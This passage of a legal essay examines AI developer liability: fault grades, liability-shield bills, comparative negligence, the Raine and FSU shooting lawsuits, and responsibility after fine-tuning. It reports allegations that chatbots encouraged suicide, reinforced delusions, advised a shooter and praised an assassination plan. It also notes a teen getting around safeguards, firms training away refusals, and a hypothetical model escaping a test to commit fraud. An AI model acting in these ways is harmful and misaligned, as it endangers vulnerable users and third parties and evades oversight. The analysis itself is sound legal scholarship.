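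Under English law, the kind of injury also matters. A business cannot use a contract term to escape liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, however slight. Many contracts also specify a degree of fault, by limiting liability "except for gross negligence or willful misconduct". Since California and Texas define gross negligence differently, the choice of governing law can decide who bears the loss.

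Regulators also consider the degree of fault, although fines go to public funds and don't compensate the customer. Under Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, national authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. Negligence is enough for a fine, but a deliberate violation would presumably count toward the infringement's gravity, which the Commission must consider when it sets the amount. The offense is breaking the Act's rules, so the Commission could fine a developer that withheld required information from downstream firms even if nobody was hurt.

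### Bills that would excuse ordinary negligence

Some American proposals would shield developers from liability unless their fault reached a specified grade. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one in June 2025, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It would make a developer immune from civil claims over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish both a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behavior, and explain the model's known failures to professionals. It would lose immunity for harm caused by not updating these documents within 30 days of finding a significant new failure.

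The immunity would cover ordinary negligence, and apparently also gross negligence in states that define it without requiring awareness of the danger, but not recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill defines a false or misleading answer as an "error" only if a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm, so the immunity applies to the kind of mistake that negligence law is supposed to discourage.

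The customer in the pharmacy case could still sue the developer, because no pharmacist used the assistant. If a pharmacist had consulted it and passed on the wrong dose, the customer would lose the claim against the developer and would mainly have to sue the pharmacist. The bill's definition of a developer covers the fine-tuner and perhaps a pharmacy chain that offers the assistant under its own brand. PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, listed the bill as still in committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

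Illinois considered a liability shield for much larger disasters in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill covers "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model's autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a report on its test results would be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield would also require the developer to have followed the protocol before release, but not afterwards.

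The result is strange compared with ordinary tort law. A careless developer would still owe compensation to one customer with liver damage but could owe nothing to the families of a hundred people killed with a chemical weapon that its model helped make.

OpenAI endorsed Illinois bill SB 3444 in April 2026, but a month later its representative told the state senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The bill went back to the Assignments committee on May 22 without passing, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. In July, the state enacted a different bill, SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*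 notes that injured people have no right to sue under SB 315.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a shield that developers would lose at a lower degree of fault. Government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that volunteered and passed would not be liable when other people misused their models to cause harm. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, whereas gross negligence would not necessarily remove the RISE Act's protection. Ball's shield would probably not apply to the pharmacy case, because the customer who asked an ordinary question about a painkiller did not misuse the model. It could apply if a court regarded the fine-tuner's careless training as misuse.

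Ball also wrote a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which contains no such shield. It would have courts consider how the developer distributed the model and who had material control over it when the harm occurred, without creating a presumption for or against liability.

### The dispute over shields

Ball argues mainly from technologies that everything else depends on. He thinks AI will become as basic as the telephone, and someone defrauded over the telephone can't sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which one ape discovers and sells spring water that gives human intelligence to those who drink it. If the seller were liable for everything its customers later did with their intelligence, nobody could stay in that business. But he accepts that a developer should probably face liability if its own model escaped from a test and began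 defrauding people.

Under negligence, the seller would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, an important limit that the analogy leaves out. Ball answers that nearly any human action is a foreseeable use of intelligence, so foreseeability would hardly limit the claims. But a harm can be foreseeable even when there is no reasonable precaution against it, and under Hand's formula the developer is then not negligent. Developers also train their models to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones, which gives them far more opportunities to take care than a phone company has with its lines.

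Ball's practical objections are stronger. One is that claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If the agent caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had done wrong. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation program for vaccine injuries. But those costs are an objection to lawsuits in general, and a liability shield that leaves victims with no claim and no compensation program doesn't fix them.

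Another argument for immunity is that it encourages candor. Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that companies with less to fear from lawsuits could be more open about their practices, which would help others prevent harm. The RISE Act follows this logic by making disclosure a condition of immunity. Senator Lummis's office stresses in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their duty to check what the AI tells them. A doctor can often do this better than a distant developer. But these safeguards miss flaws that nobody has looked for, since developers need disclose only the failures they know about and a doctor cannot check for a flaw that is still unknown.

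In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" because a developer would get almost complete protection for meeting a weak requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, says that the law of highly dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Anthropic also opposed the bill. OpenAI had defended the approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

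A recklessness threshold can give a developer a financial reason to skip the dosing test. Skipping it saves $20,000, and if a shield covers the resulting injury, the developer pays nothing. The victim or a professional who relied on the model usually bears the $1,000,000 loss. Ball's audits might catch the omission if the auditor's standard required the test. SB 3444 would leave the developer to write its own protocol.

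Other proposals would make it easier to hold developers liable. Under a Rhode Island bill described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), if an AI's conduct resembled a tort that requires a particular state of mind, such as intent, the court would presume that the AI had that state of mind unless the defendant proved otherwise. The claimant would therefore not need to find a culpable human. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would drop grades of fault for catastrophic harm and make frontier developers strictly liable.

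Congress has not settled the matter. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach or how serious the fault would have to be.

### Weil's case for punitive damages without recklessness

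Weil has argued since 2024 that courts should award punitive damages for some AI accidents even if the developer was not reckless. He is concerned about harm too large for any developer to pay for or any insurer to cover. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company no reason to worry about losses beyond its assets and insurance, because bankruptcy is the worst that can happen to it. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the company would not pay even that much.

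Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion, and releasing its model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $2 million. The remaining $98 million is risk that it imposes on everyone else for free. Suppose also that the same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident instead, with losses of $5 million that a court can easily make the developer pay. Weil would collect for the larger risk in the smaller case:

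punitive damages = uncovered expected harm ÷ probability of the smaller accident = $98 million ÷ 0.1 = $980 million

Weil drops the requirement of fault because a developer can follow every custom of its industry and still impose an enormous risk that it will never have to pay for. Without that requirement, a developer would expect before release to pay as much as the harm it expects to cause, whatever its grade of fault, and would have reason to spend accordingly on prevention.

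American courts would struggle to adopt this on their own. The award in the example is 196 times the compensation, far above the Supreme Court's usual limit. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and most of Weil's damages would be for hypothetical harm to such people. Someone would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability. Experts disagree about such figures by factors of a thousand or more, and the award would vary just as much.

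The approach works only if the smaller accident and the disaster have a common cause. An agent that steals money to complete a task may reveal a failure of control that could later cause much greater harm, so punishing the developer for the theft would encourage it to fix the underlying problem. A wrong painkiller dose reveals much less about catastrophic risk, so Weil's argument would add little to that customer's award. A court also couldn't use the approach to address a danger that didn't cause smaller accidents first.

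## The user's part: careless reliance and deliberate misuse

Even when a developer is at fault, the user may have been careless or malicious too. Sometimes the user is the person injured, like the pharmacy customer who ignored the warning. In other cases the user harms someone else, for example by carrying out an attack planned with a chatbot's help. Developers tend to call both kinds of conduct misuse, but courts treat them differently. Careless users who sue over their own injuries may lose some or all of their compensation. The victim of a user's attack has usually done nothing wrong, so the court must instead decide how much responsibility, if any, the developer shares with the attacker.

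### When the injured user was careless

Under contributory negligence, any carelessness by the claimant that helped cause the injury defeats the whole claim. English judges adopted the rule in 1809, when they refused compensation to a man who rode too fast into a pole the defendant had left across the road. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply it, as does the District of Columbia in most cases. Courts traditionally make an exception if the defendant was reckless. In those states the customer could recover nothing from a developer that skipped the dosing test, but full compensation from one that ran the test and ignored the failure.

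Nearly all other states use comparative negligence, which reduces the award by the claimant's share of fault. In the pure form, which California and New York use, the reduction is the only effect:

award = loss × (1 − claimant's share of fault)

Most states add a cutoff. Under the 50% bar, which Colorado and Georgia use, claimants get nothing if their share is 50% or more. Under the 51% bar, which applies in Texas, Illinois and (since 2023) Florida, they get nothing if their share is more than 50%. The customer with $1,000,000 in losses would receive these amounts:

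| Rule | Customer 10% at fault | Customer 50% at fault | Customer 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $900,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| 50% bar | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 51% bar | $900,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The two bars differ only when the claimant is exactly half at fault, but an even split is an obvious compromise for a divided jury. Under either bar, a single percentage point can be worth half a million dollars to the customer, and jurors who know about the bar may choose their percentages accordingly.

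When there are several defendants, most states compare the claimant's share of fault with the defendants' combined share. Suppose a jury assigns 45% to the pharmacy chain, 30% to the customer, 15% to the fine-tuner and 10% to the developer. In most states, neither bar would prevent the customer from recovering. Wisconsin compares the claimant with each defendant separately, so the customer could recover from the chain but not from the fine-tuner or the developer. Wisconsin's approach would often benefit developers, because they are usually further from the injury than the deployer and may have a smaller share than the user.

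### English, German, French and Chinese rules

England's Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 ended contributory negligence as a complete defense. Judges instead reduce the damages as far as they think just and equitable, given the claimant's share of responsibility. The Act sets no cutoff, so a customer who was 55% at fault for a $1 million loss would still receive $450,000.

Section 254 of the German Civil Code has no fixed cutoff either. Judges mainly consider how much each side's conduct contributed to the damage, then how serious each side's fault was. They can ignore a trivial lapse, or reduce the award to nothing if the claimant's contribution was overwhelming. The section also covers what claimants do after the injury. Prompt treatment usually prevents lasting liver damage from an acetaminophen overdose, so a customer who ignored two days of vomiting could lose part of the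 award even if trusting the assistant had been reasonable.

French courts reduce compensation when the victim's fault contributed to the harm. The defendant escapes liability entirely only if that fault was the sole cause, or if the defendant could neither foresee nor prevent it. A pharmacy chain that displays a warning because it expects wrong answers would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee a customer believing one. A 2017 government draft would have allowed reductions for bodily injury only when the victim's fault was gross, but it has not become law.

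Article 1173 of China's Civil Code lets a court reduce the defendant's liability if the victim was at fault for causing or worsening the damage. Under article 1174, the defendant owes nothing for damage the victim caused intentionally. Chinese law therefore separates a careless overdose from a deliberate one more sharply than English or American law, under which a defendant can sometimes be liable for both.

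### Warnings, age and mental illness

The on-screen warning is a precaution, so it makes the pharmacy chain look more careful, and it makes the customer who ignored it look less careful. The customer's share of fault would be much greater for ignoring a warning that appeared beside the dose, named the danger, and offered a button to call a pharmacist than for ignoring a single line under every answer. But the app carries a pharmacy's name, so a customer who reads "check with a pharmacist" there might reasonably assume that a pharmacist had already approved the answers.

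Courts also consider how easily the user could have checked the answer. The customer could have read the acetaminophen limit on the packet in a few seconds. Other advice is much harder for a layperson to check. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a 2026 suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. She had no packet to check the schedule against, although OpenAI could reply that people generally know to ask a doctor before stopping a seizure medicine. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A jury might blame him less if it thought the religious tone had won his trust.

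American and English courts usually compare a child with a reasonable child of the same age. In 1966 the English Court of Appeal refused to blame a 13-year-old girl who was hit by an overtaking car after a lorry driver beckoned her across the road. A court might be similarly lenient with a child who trusts a chatbot's confident answer. In Germany, children under seven are never at fault, and older ones are at fault only if they were mature enough to understand the danger. French courts can be harsher. In 1984 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a ruling that halved the compensation for the death of a five-year-old who had run into a road.

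Courts disagree more about mental illness. American courts generally ignore it when they judge an adult who has injured someone else, but many consider it when the ill person is the claimant. In Germany, people whose illness prevented them from exercising free will are not at fault. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness could reduce his share of fault, but OpenAI could also argue that the illness caused the harm.

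Common-law courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that ended everyone else's responsibility, but they make an exception when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the police liable for a prisoner's suicide because officers had guarded him carelessly despite knowing he was a suicide risk. The judges halved the damages because the prisoner was of sound mind. New Jersey's Supreme Court had gone further in 1988, allowing no reduction for a hospital patient who had injured herself, because the hospital's duty was to protect her from self-harm.

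### *Raine v. OpenAI*

A California court may have to decide whether a chatbot's developer is in a similar position. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it, according to TechSpot. He died in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him detailed instructions. The family's law firm, Edelson (2026), lists claims for wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices.

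OpenAI responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. To the extent that anything had, it said, the death was caused "directly and proximately, in whole or in part," by Adam's misuse, unauthorized use or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). "In whole" would be a complete defense, and "in part" is a fallback, which would let a jury that blamed OpenAI assign a percentage of the fault to Adam as well.

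OpenAI's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was not to blame for Adam's suicide. They said he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and cited an FAQ page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers without checking them, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, accused the company of shifting blame onto the teenager.

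The complete defense will be hard to win. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and so should count as the sole cause. OpenAI also relies on its usage policies, which PC Gamer notes prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. But the prohibition suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use, because companies seldom prohibit things they can't foresee. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working, but they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

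The partial defense is more plausible. AB 316, the California statute that bars developers from blaming the AI's autonomy, still lets them present evidence of other people's fault. Under the state's pure comparative fault rule, if a jury assigned Adam 20% of the fault, his parents' award would fall by 20%. But the jurors would have to compare him with other 16-year-olds, and they might follow the New Jersey court's reasoning if they thought OpenAI should have protected users from themselves. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter mainly for causation, because OpenAI can argue that he might have died anyway.

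How hard it was to get around the safeguards could also affect whether OpenAI was negligent. If it took skill, OpenAI may have been careful enough, and there would then be no developer negligence to compare with the user's. If a distressed teenager could do it with a simple excuse, the safeguards were probably inadequate.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine. Five of the eight cases in the original motion concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The same misuse defense could therefore lead to quite different shares of fault. Tech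 Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits in the same court in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court or jury appears to have ruled on the misuse defense yet.

### When the user harms someone else

One of the coordinated suits concerns the Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. OpenAI asked a federal court to halt a related suit until the state case was over, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. The Daily Journal reports that he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that the known risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

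If users harm others through carelessness, the developer usually remains responsible for its own part. A parent who trusts the assistant and gives a child too much painkiller has made the mistake that the developer should have guarded against. Courts are more reluctant to hold a company liable for someone's deliberate choice to do harm. They may treat that choice as a superseding cause, which frees the company from liability however careless it was.

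American courts usually decide whether someone else's crime excuses a careless defendant by asking whether the crime was foreseeable. It does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability by arguing that the burglar chose to come in. The victim must still prove the rest of a negligence claim, so selling a kitchen knife does not by itself make the seller liable for a stabbing.

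English judges are more restrictive and generally recognize no duty to prevent other people's deliberate wrongs unless, for example, the defendant created the danger or was supposed to control the wrongdoer. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the government could be liable after young offenders damaged a yacht while escaping, because the officers supervising them had gone to bed. A developer doesn't have custody of its users, but it controls the software that answers them and can close their accounts. Whether seeing a user's messages creates a duty to act on them is a separate dispute.

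Courts may also distinguish between information and encouragement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. When Chail had earlier told a Replika companion chatbot that this was his purpose, it replied, "That's very wise." The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability. Krook adds that under English criminal law even a few encouraging words can make a person an accessory. Civil courts use different rules, but a developer will surely find it easier to defend a model that answered a factual question than one that praised an assassination plan.

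### How much is left for the developer

If the attack does not end the developer's responsibility, fault has to be divided between a careless company and a deliberate attacker. California lets juries assign each a percentage. In a 1991 case about an assault in a bar's parking lot, the jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar for its poor security and 5% to the victim. The appeal court limited the bar's payment for pain and suffering to 20% of those damages.

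If each party owes only its own share of the damages, the victim can be left with very little, because few attackers can pay. The company's share is also likely to be smaller when the attack it should have guarded against is more vicious. The American Law Institute therefore recommends an exception for defendants who are liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. They would owe the attacker's share as well as their own.

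Suppose a user attacks a stranger and causes $5 million in losses, and a jury assigns 90% of the responsibility to the user and 10% to the developer. If each owed only its own share, the developer would pay $500,000. Under the Institute's rule, the victim could collect all $5 million from the developer, which could then try to recover $4.5 million from the user. The rule would cover a developer that left out a filter for violent plans, but perhaps not one whose only fault was a generally rushed release.

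Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in a 1997 case about a man shot by a gunman in a shopping center's parking lot. It held that the negligent businesses couldn't reduce their share of the fault by having the jury assign some of it to the gunman. The legislature changed this in 2023 for owners and operators of property, but the new provision does not mention software developers.

German courts decide the all-or-nothing question by asking what the duty was meant to prevent. In a 1972 Federal Court of Justice case, an accident had blocked traffic, and impatient drivers damaged a footpath and cycle path by using them to get around it. The driver who caused the accident did not have to pay for this damage, because the others had freely chosen to drive there and the traffic rules that the first driver broke were not meant to prevent that.

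The outcome changes if the duty exists to prevent deliberate wrongs. In 2009 a teenager killed 15 people in and around Winnenden with a pistol that his father had left unsecured, and a Stuttgart court convicted the father of negligent homicide. That was a criminal case, but rules on locking up guns would serve the same purpose in a civil one. Like a gun safe, a filter for violent requests is meant to prevent deliberate wrongs, but German courts have not settled whether a developer must have such a filter.

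In France, another person's crime excuses the defendant only if it was the sole cause or if the defendant could neither foresee nor prevent it. But French judges can also limit liability through causation. When a thief crashes a car whose owner left the keys inside, they have often refused to hold the owner liable.

If a German or French court holds both the developer and the attacker liable, the victim can generally collect the full amount from either. The developer's share then matters only for its claim against the attacker, which may be worthless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes the same approach to defective software. Courts may reduce an award because the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the damage.

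### The Florida State University suits

On April 17, 2025, a shooting at Florida State University killed two people and wounded several others. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused student on the time, place and weapons, according to Fortune (2026). The student had pleaded not guilty as of May 2026, according to PBS.

That month Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, sued both OpenAI and the student in federal court. In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she anticipates the misuse defense by alleging that the student used ChatGPT "in the manner in which it was intended, but in a malicious manner," and that OpenAI was well aware this could happen. She argues that any human who read the conversations together would have seen an attack coming, and that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to refuse such requests and pass them to a human reviewer. She also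 alleges gross negligence and asks for punitive damages.

Joshi will have difficulty proving causation. By her own account, ChatGPT explained how to use a shotgun, but the shotgun did not fire and the gunman switched to a handgun. The advice about the shotgun may therefore not have contributed to any of the injuries. Her claims about the handgun, the timing and the lack of human review are stronger, but she would still have to persuade a jury that a refusal or a call to the police would probably have prevented her husband's death.

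OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions," according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. By late October it was seeking dismissal of three suits. OpenAI also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A widow suing over the shooting responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

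OpenAI says it couldn't have known, but it is hard to believe that the company couldn't foresee violent people asking ChatGPT for help. Joshi's claim that the design was unsafe requires only that OpenAI could foresee this. Her claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone to this attack depends much more on what the student typed and when.

The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motions. A judge in another Florida district rejected some similar arguments in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, AP reported, and let product liability claims over the app's design proceed. Her ruling does not bind the court in Tallahassee. It also leaves open whether a user's crime ends the developer's responsibility, because the boy harmed only himself.

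Another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has an unusually strong reason to win these cases before trial. If a jury found it negligent, Florida's 1997 rule might prevent the company from assigning most of the fault to the gunman.

### The White House position on misuse

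Congress could settle the question instead of the courts. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a national policy framework for AI. According to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, the framework's position is that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Supporters of limits on liability share Ball's worry about developers having to answer for every possible use, and add that the cost would push development to countries with weaker rules. Opponents reply that with those limits, companies would have little reason to make their systems safer before release.

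Joshi could accept the White House's principle and still press her claim, because she blames OpenAI for its own design choices as well as for what the gunman did with them. If Congress enacted the principle narrowly, it would protect developers only from paying for crimes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which negligence law already does. A broad version would protect them even if they had carelessly left out an obvious safeguard. Congress gave gun makers similar protection in 2005, when it barred most suits against them over crimes committed with their guns, with exceptions that include knowingly breaking laws on the sale of guns.

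Any such statute would need to define misuse. OpenAI has called a teenager's conversations about suicide misuse, partly because its terms prohibit them. If Congress left the definition to the terms of use, developers could widen their immunity by prohibiting more uses. A pharmacy app's terms might forbid customers to take any dose without asking a pharmacist, and the customer with liver damage would then count as having misused the app.

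Officials don't agree on the direction. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft bill that appeared two days before the framework, would require chatbot developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to The Fulcrum. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Its attorney general has since called for a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

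## Fine-tuning and other changes that shift responsibility

Unlike users, who can only give a model instructions, fine-tuners and deployers can change the model itself or the software around it. A large enough change, which lawyers call a substantial modification, can make them responsible as the model's maker. The idea comes from physical products, where a buyer can rebuild a machine so thoroughly that it would be unfair to blame the original manufacturer for what it does.

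Three cases show how far the rules differ. First, the fine-tuner in the pharmacy case trains a hosted copy on ordinary pharmacy conversations and accidentally weakens its refusals. Second, a firm downloads a model's published weights, deliberately trains away its refusals and sells the result as an "uncensored" assistant. The assistant then helps a user poison someone. Third, a pharmacy chain uses the developer's model unaltered, with a system prompt that limits it to discussing the medicines the chain sells. The model still recommends a toxic dose.

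### Guards removed from machines

American courts have decided cases similar to that of the uncensored assistant, involving machines altered after sale. In one, a worker was injured by a plastic-molding machine after the employer cut a hole in its safety gate to suit the production line. New York's highest court held in 1980 that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it had reason to expect the change, because the gate was safe when the machine was sold. In 1984, New Jersey's Supreme Court instead allowed claims if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

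New York softened its rule in 1998, after a teenager lost a hand in a supermarket's meat grinder that no longer had its guard. The manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn people not to use the grinder without the guard. A federal jury assigned 5% of the two companies' responsibility to the manufacturer and 95% to the supermarket.

The developer of a published model would find it harder to give such a warning. The grinder's manufacturer could have fixed a notice to the machine, where the worker would have seen it, but a firm that removes a model's refusals can delete the warnings too.

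### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

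For hosted models, responsibility depends largely on whether a change was "outside the manufacturer's control". Manufacturers control changes they make, authorize or consent to, and they keep control of a product while they can still supply updates. A developer that fine-tunes a copy of its model on its own servers, using a customer's data, has control, so the customer doesn't replace it as manufacturer. Nor can the developer escape liability by showing that the copy became defective only after the original model's release. The customer may also be liable if it sells the copy under its own name.

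Control over changes to published weights is less clear. The developer took no part in making the uncensored assistant, but open licenses expressly permit modification, which looks like consent. The European Union states in its recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that manufacturers do not consent to someone else's component merely by making it technically possible to add or by not prohibiting it. A license to modify goes further, but if it counted as consent, the developer would remain liable for versions it had never seen, so courts may well look for a narrower reading.

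The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some developers that publish weights will not be liable under it. A university laboratory could qualify for this exemption. A company that publishes a model to attract customers for its paid services would have a weaker claim to it. Where the exemption applies, a business that builds the model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects even though the developer is not.

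Modifiers have a defense if they can prove that the defect lies in a part of the product their change did not affect. This defense suits a garage that fits new brakes to a car with a faulty engine. But fine-tuning can alter behavior throughout a model, so a fine-tuner would struggle to identify an unaffected part.

### The AI Act and the one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on providers but does not decide who pays compensation. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg still expect courts to consult these duties when defining reasonable care. They also argue that people harmed by a breach could sue under the German rule on protective statutes.

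Under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and some medical devices, a business becomes a system's provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a high-risk purpose to a system meant for something else. The pharmacy chain could become a provider this way if its assistant counted as a medical device that needed an outside safety assessment. A modification is substantial if the system's initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so there is no baseline for judging a change.

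Experts disagree about how little it takes to change a system's purpose. Hacker and Holweg think that a human resources department becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as it runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the results. Schnurr finds it less clear whether the department becomes a provider when staff rank candidates themselves and use a general assistant only to summarize and compare résumés. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers.

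For general-purpose models, the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As an indication, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A common estimate of that computation is

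training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the developer trained a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), using about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a fine-tuner would be a third of that, or 10²⁵. Training the same model on 50 million tokens of pharmacy conversations takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/67,000 of the threshold. A fine-tuner that cannot learn or estimate how much compute the original training used would use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

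The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its compute threshold for treating the modifier as a provider. It reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a change that large would affect systemic risk. But removing a model's refusals can take very little computation, so the modification made by the firm selling the uncensored assistant would probably fall far below the threshold too. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could still treat that firm as a provider because it had made the model much more dangerous.

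According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's guidelines do not specify who is responsible for changes below the threshold, which implies that the original provider remains responsible even for changes it did not make. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may help determine whether the customer or the provider made the modification.

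### Two American proposals

Durbin and Hawley's US Senate bill, summarized in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified an AI system or intentionally misused it. Stripping a model's refusals would very likely count as a substantial modification, but the summary does not define the term, so it is hard to tell how the bill would treat a change that weakened refusals unintentionally. The original developer could still be liable alongside the modifier if both had contributed to the harm.

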